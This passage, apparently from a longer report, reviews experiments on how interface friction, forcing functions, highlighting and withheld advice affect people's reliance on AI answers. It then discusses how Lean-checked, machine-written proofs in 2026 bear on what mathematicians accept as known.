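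The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they differed widely in how often they caught wrong answers, which can be estimated from the published averages. If people accept a share *A* of the answers and judge a share *Q* correctly, the wrong answers they catch make up (*Q* − *A* + 0.3)/2 of all answers, where 0.3 is the share of answers that were wrong. For the group with model-written explanations, this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3)/2, or 12% of all answers, which is about 40% of the wrong ones.

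| What people saw | Time per correct judgment | Right answers accepted (estimate) | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 74% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 40% |

The explanations made people faster and better at accepting right answers, but much worse at catching wrong ones. Kelly's lenses make the model look for faults in the answer instead of defending it, so they might lead people to reject too many answers.

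Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that showing people search results with selected quotations avoided both problems, at least for a while. Working at Google DeepMind, they asked people to check sentences written by Gemini and gave them different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. On the sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, the search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right, and did not measurably reduce accuracy when its verdict was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts led people to follow its mistakes.

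This supports Kelly's rule against verdicts. It also suggests that the most useful addition is evidence from outside the conversation, which the Suite does not supply. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly concluded from earlier experiments that an AI system's explanations improve decisions only in the rare cases where they make its advice easy to verify.

A trial of the Suite should therefore give all participants the same answers and sources, and compare at least four groups. The first would get no help, and the second would get the Suite's findings. The third would see flags on randomly chosen phrases, to test whether the findings matter or people just read more carefully when interrupted. The fourth would use a short checklist instead of a model, with questions such as "Is the claim as strong in the source as in the answer?" All four groups should have the same amount of time,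 and everyone should be able to answer "I don't know".

Most of the answers should be right, as they usually are in ordinary use. The researchers should score right and wrong answers separately, because an average can hide a lack of improvement on the wrong ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but brought no significant gain on those it got wrong.

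The earlier formula for reviewing a model's answers shows how many more wrong answers the Suite must help people catch to make up for the right ones it leads them to reject. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and people who reject its answer get 60% right from memory. For every extra percentage point of the right answers they reject, they must catch at least six more percentage points of the wrong ones. If they look up the rejected questions and get 95% right, half a point is enough. The Suite is therefore much more likely to help people who can follow up its findings.

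The researchers could directly test whether people examine an answer by varying the support for its claim. Some participants would see a report listing COPD as a possibility, and others would see one confirming it with a breathing test. Both groups would get the same chatbot answer. If the Suite works, the two groups should differ more in how strongly they believe the claim when they use it than when they don't.

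The trial should also last several weeks. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' experiments, participants had more practice and were better at checking sentences on their own. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. Kelly hopes the Suite will strengthen people's judgment over time, so the last test should be done without it, to see whether people have learned to notice an unsupported "will" without pasting in the instructions.

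## Interfaces that slow the user or withhold advice

Kelly's procedure doesn't help users who never think to start it. Designers can avoid this problem by making the software pause before anyone can accept an answer. They can also have the software withhold advice on some questions, leaving people to work those out themselves.

Researchers usually call a deliberate obstacle of this kind "friction". It is supposed to make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it could only make them slower or more suspicious of every answer. Suspicion is easy to mistake for better judgment, because a suspicious user also rejects more wrong answers.

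### Thinking before seeing the advice

In medicine, a "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts a quick judgment, such as a checklist or a requirement to rule out another diagnosis before settling on one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 Americans photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs and missed it in the rest, a mistake that careful participants had a chance of noticing.

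The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- People decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Other participants either saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note about the AI's confidence, or had no AI. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. Its last row is estimated from the first two, given that the AI was right three times out of four.

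| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing designs cut the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of right answers. People with these designs still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people with a forcing design also used the AI's good suggestions less.

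Forcing seems to have improved people's judgment somewhat, as well as making them trust the AI less. Suppose they had only trusted it less, ignoring it on randomly chosen questions and answering those on their own. To get 27% right when the AI was wrong, they would have had to ignore it about 46% of the time. Their accuracy on the questions the AI got right would then have fallen by about 15 percentage points, but the estimated drop is only 5. The margins of error are wide, so this is weak evidence.

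By the same estimates, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the same designs would lower overall accuracy unless people reacted to them differently.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment does not establish whether thinking first helps more than waiting. They also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, though the average dislike was mild. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as slightly more complex than the simple ones (2.95 against 2.64) and were not significantly less willing to use them (3.62 against 3.78). A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM expects professionals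 in fields such as healthcare to tolerate friction better than consumers, who usually abandon systems that demand mental effort.

Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues compared people who enjoy thinking hard with people who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved about equally at spotting the right ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). On a stricter measure that also required the best replacement, the first group improved from 2% to 11%, while the second group's improvement, from 3% to 6%, could have been chance. The similar gains on the first measure weaken the claim that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think.

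Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy thinking hard. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a gentler method that left out part of the AI's explanation so that people had to work out the rest. In tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network, people were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and least likely with a full one. A full explanation of a path is probably easy to check, and leaving out part of it removes evidence people could have used.

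### Tests with language models

A language model often produces a long draft instead of a single choice, which makes it harder to decide what the user should think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final judgment, some participants had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps. Others had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a third group did both. The control group clicked "Proceed" without doing either.

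People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of question affects how often people accept flawed work, but not that asking a good question is better than asking none.

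Ghosh and colleagues also report the opposite result from a statistical model that allows for differences between individuals. In this model, looking for assumptions cut the odds of an accurate judgment by about half compared with the control group. The model also shows people judging the flawed plans more accurately than the sound ones, although the raw results show the reverse. Both discrepancies would disappear if the model had predicted mistakes instead of accurate judgments, so the analysis may contain an error. Until this is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence on either question.

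Participants found the what-if question more helpful, even though it was associated with the most over-reliance. Designers who choose a type of pause based on users' preferences could easily pick one that is worse at preventing over-reliance.

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting in *Who Thinks First?*. In their experiment at Google DeepMind, 398 people used summaries of four sources to write a short essay about the four-day working week. One group started with a chatbot that acted as a tutor. It offered to write text for them only after a language model detected a position and a supporting claim in their own draft. A second group had the same chatbot, but its writing feature became available after the same delay that someone in the first group had experienced, regardless of what the user had written. A third group had an unrestricted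 chatbot, and a fourth had no chatbot.

Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources without any AI help. Half the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that it did not support. People who had been required to think first finished this task faster than people who had only waited, and were better at saying what kind of error a passage contained. The two groups were about equally good at identifying the flawed passages. The people required to think first had also spent longer writing than people with the unrestricted chatbot, so the total time was about the same.

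Thinking first seems to have saved people time later, perhaps because they knew the sources better, but it did not help them catch more bad passages. Su and colleagues also recruited the waiting group later instead of randomly assigning people to think or wait, which weakens the comparison between the two.

Some kinds of friction add work that has little to do with judging an answer. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that every kind it tested increased mental demand, effort and frustration compared with ChatGPT. Many made the task feel like more work than writing without AI. One participant lost access to a response before finishing it and called having to reveal it again "a waste of time".

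### Highlighting the doubtful passages

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment in which researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tried to direct people's attention to the parts of a text that needed it. The participants were 140 Accenture research professionals (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT drafts and the prompts. They could use as much of the drafts as they liked and consult any source.

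One group of participants saw highlighting in three colours. Purple marked text that matched the prompt and outside sources, and orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue marked information from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out, and this was listed below the draft. A second group saw only the orange and blue highlighting, and a control group saw none.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions only | All three colours |
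|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

The control group also missed more errors than the groups with highlighting, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second.

Such highlights probably helped by showing people where to look. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* instead describes them as "speed bumps" that prompt people to pause and think, but the group that slowed down most caught slightly fewer omissions than the group that saw only the likely problems highlighted. The purple passages seem mostly to have given people more to read.

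The highlighting may also have been more accurate than a real product's would be, because the tool was hypothetical and people helped prepare its highlights. A working version would miss some errors and mark some correct statements as doubtful. The researchers left some planted errors unhighlighted, but the article gives no separate figures for these, so we can't tell whether highlights made people more alert in general or led them to trust whatever was unmarked.

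Even with this help, people missed nearly half the omissions, and their summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text. All three groups gave about the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Renée Richardson Gosline of MIT, quoted in Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, takes this as a sign of overconfidence. But a person can correct a marked error without learning to recognise the next one, so the people who saw highlights may have been right that they had learned no more than the others.

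Stackpole also describes how Accenture uses friction in its own work. Anyone who starts an AI project must answer four questions about its risk, and riskier projects go through additional checks. Unlike a pause before every answer, this puts the extra effort where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Positive friction and scaffolded friction

Two broader proposals would make friction a normal part of talking to an AI system. İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, define "positive friction" as a deliberate slowing of a conversation for the sake of a better long-term result. They describe five ways for an assistant to do this:

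- revealing an assumption ("I assume you mean the center of town");
- pausing to reflect;
- repeating something for emphasis;
- giving more detail than the user asked for;
- asking a question.

İnan and colleagues tested three kinds of friction (revealing assumptions, giving extra detail and asking questions) with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. On tasks such as booking a hotel, the assistant's success rate rose from 56.4% without friction to 62.8% with all three. On simulated household tasks, asking questions raised it from 51.5% to 59.0%, but using all three lowered it to 46.1%. The researchers think it fell because the assistant used up its limited steps talking.

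These results support the modest claim that an assistant does better when it checks what the user wants. They do not show that friction makes people think harder, because no person took part in the conversations. That idea comes from earlier work in psychology and design. Friction also did not increase the number of turns in the booking conversations, which averaged 4.8 both without friction and with all three kinds.

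In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding approach they call "scaffolded cognitive friction". Several AI agents would work on a question, at least one of them as a devil's advocate, and the user would see their disagreements instead of a single agreed answer. The user would then have to choose between the agents' positions and justify the choice.

They measured only what other researchers write about, using a language-processing program to sort 1,223 papers on people's use of AI published between 2023 and early 2026. In early 2026, 67.3% of the papers favoured making AI easier and more efficient to use, while 13.1% defended human control over thinking, down from 19.1% in 2025. These figures describe the interests of a research field and are not evidence that people are losing their judgment, or that arguing agents would restore it.

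Visible disagreement might help, because in the experiment on teams described earlier, people gave up right answers much more often when the AI systems agreed on a wrong one. But those systems disagreed because they had reached different answers. An agent that objects to every answer will object to the right ones too, so its objection is no evidence that an answer is wrong. The user has to judge whether the objection is sound, which is hard on the subjects where she needs help.

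Xu and colleagues suggest measuring users' effort by tracking their eye movements, but note that a person whose gaze moves back and forth between two arguments may be analysing them or may just be confused. They propose also measuring pupil size and brain activity to tell the two apart. Checking whether people reach the right answer more often would be simpler.

### When the system gives no advice

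Developers usually think of abstention as a way to avoid wrong answers, but it may also change how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026).

They started from the premise that experts often underuse good advice. They cite research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. In another study, radiologists in two of three hospital departments found AI advice so much work to consider that they stopped using it in their final judgments. Professional forecasters have also lost accuracy by discounting algorithmic advice more than laypeople do.

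Wolczynski and colleagues asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. People chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they had been right.

The AI gave one group advice on every decision. It showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the eight decisions. The researchers told this second group that the AI gave advice when it judged its input beneficial, but they had picked the two decisions at random. All the advice was sound. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, so the researchers used those to compare how often people in each group switched to the option the AI recommended.

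| | Advice every time | Selective advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 |

The effect clearly differed between the two groups, but the drop among non-experts could be due to chance. The "experts" were people who rated their own financial skills highly on a short questionnaire. How well people did on their first answers did not predict how they responded to selective advice, so the effect depended on how expert they felt.

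A company that looked only at the average would have seen almost no effect. About a quarter of the participants counted as experts, so their gain almost exactly offsets the others' loss.

The experts' acceptance of advice also changed over the session. When their first answer was poor, experts who always got advice accepted it 56.7% of the time at the start and 41.4% later. Among those with selective advice, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The decline in the first group is only suggestive (*p* = 0.08), and the whole comparison is based on 182 decisions. The gap of almost 26 points between the two groups at the end is stronger evidence (*p* = 0.013).

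Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of comparing each recommendation with their own view, and that withholding some advice gives them a break. Experts with selective advice reported less mental burden (2.1 on a five-point scale, against 2.6), while other people reported the same burden either way. But the researchers estimate that lower burden accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15-point difference in experts' acceptance.

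Perhaps the constant advice was sound but sometimes pointless. Where the selective AI stayed silent, the constant one recommended the second good option, even to people who had already chosen a good one. An expert might reasonably lose patience with advice to swap one good choice for another. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but with so few experts they could easily have missed a real effect.

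The larger limit is that the AI never gave bad advice, so accepting more of it could not hurt. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggests that selective advice had a more positive effect on experts' final answers than on other people's. If some of the advice had been wrong, the same openness might have led experts to accept more mistakes. The experiment shows how to keep confident people open to advice, which is useful when an AI is reliable, but it does not show that they became better at judging that advice.

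Withholding advice could be more useful if it depended on the question. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, which makes a model abstain when its two attempts disagree, removed many more wrong answers than right ones. With such a system, a user who saw "No advice available" would learn that the question is hard and needs her attention. The model would then do part of the work of sorting hard questions from easy ones. A user who doubts her ability would still face the hardest questions without advice, so she would need another source of help.

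### Where to put the pause

As AI systems improve, a pause before every answer becomes harder to justify. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a forcing design has the effects estimated from Buçinca and colleagues' data. Over 100 questions, users would gain about one right answer on the five that the AI got wrong and lose almost five on the 95 that it got right, making them less accurate overall. A 30-second wait for each question would also add 50 minutes.

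The software could instead pause only when a separate check flags an answer as doubtful. If that check catches half the wrong answers and flags 5% of the right ones, it would interrupt users about seven times in 100 questions. Over those 100 questions, users would on average gain about half a right answer and lose about a quarter of one. The net benefit is small, and most of it comes from the check. If the check is no better than chance, the pauses do harm again.

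The other way to improve a pause is to change what people do during it. By the earlier formula for reviewing a model's answers, someone who looks up a doubtful answer can tolerate many more false alarms than someone who relies on memory. A pause that opens the relevant source should therefore help more than a countdown, although none of these experiments compared the two.

With pay and feedback, people in Shaw and Nave's experiment rejected more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice. No interface described here has clearly achieved both. Ghosh and colleagues' question about assumptions came closest, with the lowest raw rates of both kinds of mistake, but neither rate differed significantly from the control group's. The MIT and Accenture article reports how many errors people missed, but not how many correct statements they removed. Designers need both numbers, because a pause that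 made people reject everything would catch every error but also remove every correct statement.

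## Machine-written proofs and what mathematicians accept

In mathematics, a computer program can often determine whether an answer is right, which an interface cannot do just by making a user pause over it. Mathematicians treat a statement as known once someone has proved it, and in 2026 language models began to produce proofs faster than people could read them.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, according to *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Their fellow computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards one of the results, found OpenAI's paper on it "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without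 AI help".

Aaronson was fairly sure the proof was correct because the proof checker Lean had certified it, not because it was fluently written.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, as Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A person or a language model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules. One rule allows the step from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". If any step breaks the rules, the kernel rejects the proof.

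The kernel's check does not depend on the prose around a proof or on who or what produced the proof. The rest of Lean is large and complicated, but a mistake there should not let a bad proof through as long as the kernel is correct. Because the kernel is small, experts can inspect it closely or write a second checker to compare with it.

A proof must also include details that people skip on paper before the kernel will accept it. Fortnow gives an example in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). One step in a well-known proof requires *n*ᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where *n* is the length of the input. If *k* is 3, this fails for every length from 2 to 9 and holds from 10 onwards. Mathematicians usually ignore the short inputs, but a Lean proof has to deal with them separately. Fortnow found that another step, which he thought too obvious to mention in print, was very complicated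 to formalize. Before he published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much harder result in the same area, so the effort needed to formalize proofs seems to be falling fast.

Mathematicians had already chosen this test for their own work. Peter Scholze used Lean, with volunteers' help, to convince himself that one of his difficult proofs was correct. In September 2026 Tristan Buckmaster held back one of his group's results on the equations of fluid flow because the Lean check had not finished.

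### What the checker leaves to people

Lean shows that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and axioms, the assumptions mathematicians accept without proof. It cannot show that the formal statement means what its readers think. "Every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Readers can also be misled by an unexpected definition. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 when both numbers have the type "natural number", so a carelessly stated theorem about differences might not mean what its writer intended.

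In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch warns that Lean might verify a different theorem from the intended one. He thinks this is a bigger problem than bugs in Lean itself, though he expects people to find and fix some of those. Axioms are easier to check. A user can add a false axiom and then prove anything, but Lean can list every axiom that a proof depends on.

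A paper's printed result can differ from its formal version. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a paper refuting the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption that a standard logic problem always takes exponential time to solve. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. The difference hardly matters to the main conclusion, but anyone who cites the printed bound is citing a result that Lean did not check.

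In its paper on the same problem, Anthropic discloses that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The headline is misleading, because Lean checked the formal proof and its kernel is not a language model. But the models that compared the two versions might share a misunderstanding with the model that wrote the proof.

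A person can close most of this gap without reading the whole proof. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, asks AI companies to supply a "challenge file" with each formal proof. The file contains the theorem and the definitions it needs. A tool called Comparator then checks that the proof establishes exactly that theorem and uses only permitted axioms. An expert still has to read the file, but it may be only a few pages long even when the proof runs to thousands.

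### A counterexample anyone can check

Some results need no proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant shows whether the map is reversible near a given point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible. A spiral staircase seen from above shows how this could fail, because neighbouring steps never overlap but steps a full turn apart do.

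In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a map that breaks the conjecture, using the company's model Claude Fable. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, it turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into the three numbers

*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A reader can see at once that the map sends the point (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0). It sends (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same place. At that second point, *xy* is −3/2 and *u* is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0. Since two points have the same image, the map has no inverse. The reader still has to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some routine algebra.

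The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. Because the check is so quick, nobody had to trust Alpöge or his employer, and he could announce the result in a joking social media post, which Monash Lens quotes as the title of *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also checked the map in Isabelle, a different proof assistant (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

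Checking the arithmetic was more reliable than asking a chatbot. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude about the conjecture a couple of days later. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the question rested on a false premise, probably because its training ended before the discovery.

This is a full examination, because a reader who tried a faulty map would see the calculation fail. But checking the map doesn't explain why it works. Tao counted 1,299 coefficients in the determinant that must equal zero, while a general polynomial of this degree has only 120 adjustable coefficients. He later worked through a geometric explanation that accounts for most of why the map works, but he found no fully satisfying reason for one step.

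### A proof that experts have read

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns how much of its input a computer must read. A quantum computer can sometimes answer a question about a long string of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary computer needs, but the best-known examples depend on a special pattern in the string. The new theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions, no such exponential saving is possible on most strings.

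The startup Physical Superintelligence explains the reasoning in PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). After *T* readings, the quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the string, with degree at most 2*T*. The theorem says that if this polynomial varies much, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it, however long the string is. In the company's small example,

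*f* = 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, far more than flipping any other. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, and continue until the answer is nearly settled. It never needs exponentially more readings than the quantum computer.

PSI's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August, then read the proof and wrote a shorter account for other experts.

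Aaronson, who posed the problem with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because experts had gone through it and understood it. Both are forms of deference, but they guard against different failures. Lean should catch mistakes like the one later found in an attempted proof that Aaronson wrote about in 2019. The experts could judge whether the formal theorem was the one people cared about and explain how the argument works.

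Readers can also misunderstand what a correct theorem implies. One computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the result had ended the dream of quantum supremacy, meaning quantum computers that far outperform ordinary ones. Aaronson replied that it rules out only one kind of advantage, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. The result does not affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers, for example.

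### A proof without a human reader

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The problem compares two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products, and the only difference is that half the products in the determinant have a minus sign.

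That small difference greatly affects the number of steps needed. A shortcut gives the determinant of the 20-by-20 grid in a few thousand steps, while the best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps for an *n*-by-*n* grid. VP is the class of formulas computable with reasonably few additions and multiplications, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. According to the new theorem, the permanent is not in VP, so it has no such shortcut.

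In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow gives Anthropic's bound. The number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power *c*(log *n*)^(4/3), for some positive constant *c*. A fixed power of *n*, written *n*ᵏ, equals 2 to the power *k* log *n*. Since (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log *n*, no fixed power is enough. The result does not settle whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. Fortnow considers that question still far out of reach.

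*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper credited only to Claude, with about 73,000 lines of Lean. At 45 lines per printed page, the Lean version is about 23 times as long as the paper. Anthropic said that no mathematician had checked the proof when it was released.

Aaronson accepted both companies' proofs the next day. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he wrote that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what journals normally require, though he had so far understood little of the arguments. He seems right, since human referees rarely check every line and sometimes miss serious mistakes.

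A person still has to check the definitions. Fortnow explains that a calculation in VP may reuse its intermediate results any number of times. If the Lean definition had forbidden this, the kernel could have accepted a correct proof of a much weaker theorem. An expert could rule out that mistake by reading a short definition, without reading the 73,000 lines.

### Whether an unread proof gives knowledge

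Philosophers had argued about a similar case decades earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and used a computer to check them, because the work was far too much to do by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether mathematicians knew this theorem. He argued that a mathematician should be able to survey a proof, that is, read it through and check it in full. Nobody had surveyed this proof, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the computer had worked properly. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must change the traditional idea of proof to allow something like an experiment.

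Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes proofs that the others can follow. Later he only reports that he has verified a result, and the Martians begin to treat "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

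Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people find out that they have one, and is not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, a computer is just another way to find out. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that long calculations by hand also depend on the assumption that somebody calculated correctly, so computers did not introduce this kind of evidence into mathematics. Tyler Burge later argued that relying on a computer need not make a person's knowledge of a theorem empirical.

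Ordinary practice supports Detlefsen and Luker. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, a central result in his field, and trusted its authors and the others who had presumably read it.

The VP ≠ VNP proof goes further, because at first nobody may have followed it. Appel and Haken at least understood the strategy of their proof, but a model devised both the strategy and the details of this one. Hardwig's chain of trust had to end with someone who has the evidence, but here it ended with a computation that anyone can repeat.

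That still seems enough to know that the theorem is true. A language model that merely announced the theorem would be in Simon's position, but anyone can run the Lean proof on their own computer. The kernel has also checked a vast number of unrelated proofs, while Appel and Haken wrote their program for a single problem. Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt about the four-colour theorem in 2005 by formalizing its proof in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

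Knowing why a theorem is true is harder, and checking a proof doesn't guarantee it. As a student, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a proof for his adviser, but he recalls that he "had nothing" when the adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

### Credit, refereeing and understanding

Mathematicians' organizations have mostly worried about understanding and responsibility. In June 2026 a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed. It holds human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their papers, even when they use automated tools, and reserves credit for people. It also states that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review. By these standards, a paper credited only to Claude has no proper author, even if its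 proof is sound.

AGMAI drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians and proposed a separate route for proofs that nobody understands yet. Companies should:

- name the model and publish the prompts and estimated cost;
- formalize the proof as far as possible, or state clearly what remains unformalized;
- report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve;
- fund the work of understanding the proof, but not direct it.

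The group would prefer that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether. A week later OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, and Aaronson says the group recommended the release. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring the group's central request, denied that the release advanced mathematics, and called it "a demonstration of power". This complaint is about who chooses the problems and what counts as progress, which a Lean certificate does not settle.

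Others think the objection protects mathematicians more than mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no reason to leave problems unsolved just to keep a familiar way of working.

Both sides value understanding, and some mathematicians have proposed a practical way to reward it. The field has traditionally given most credit to whoever proves a theorem first. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), thirty-two mathematicians who met in October recommend moving away from this, especially when an AI system can find the proof with little effort. They say that turning a machine's proof into readable mathematics deserves credit as a contribution to knowledge. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, would similarly reward "motivated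 explanations", since proofs were only ever a stand-in for understanding.

Refereeing is under more immediate pressure. The website that published Kretschmer (*On AI Disclosures*, 2026) observes that AI has made papers easy to produce, but they still take a lot of work to referee. Kretschmer wants journals to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. Trombetti (*ProofForum*, 2026) has built a public site where mathematicians can examine and correct machine-written results. Lean could do the line-by-line checking, leaving referees to judge whether a theorem is correctly stated, new and important.

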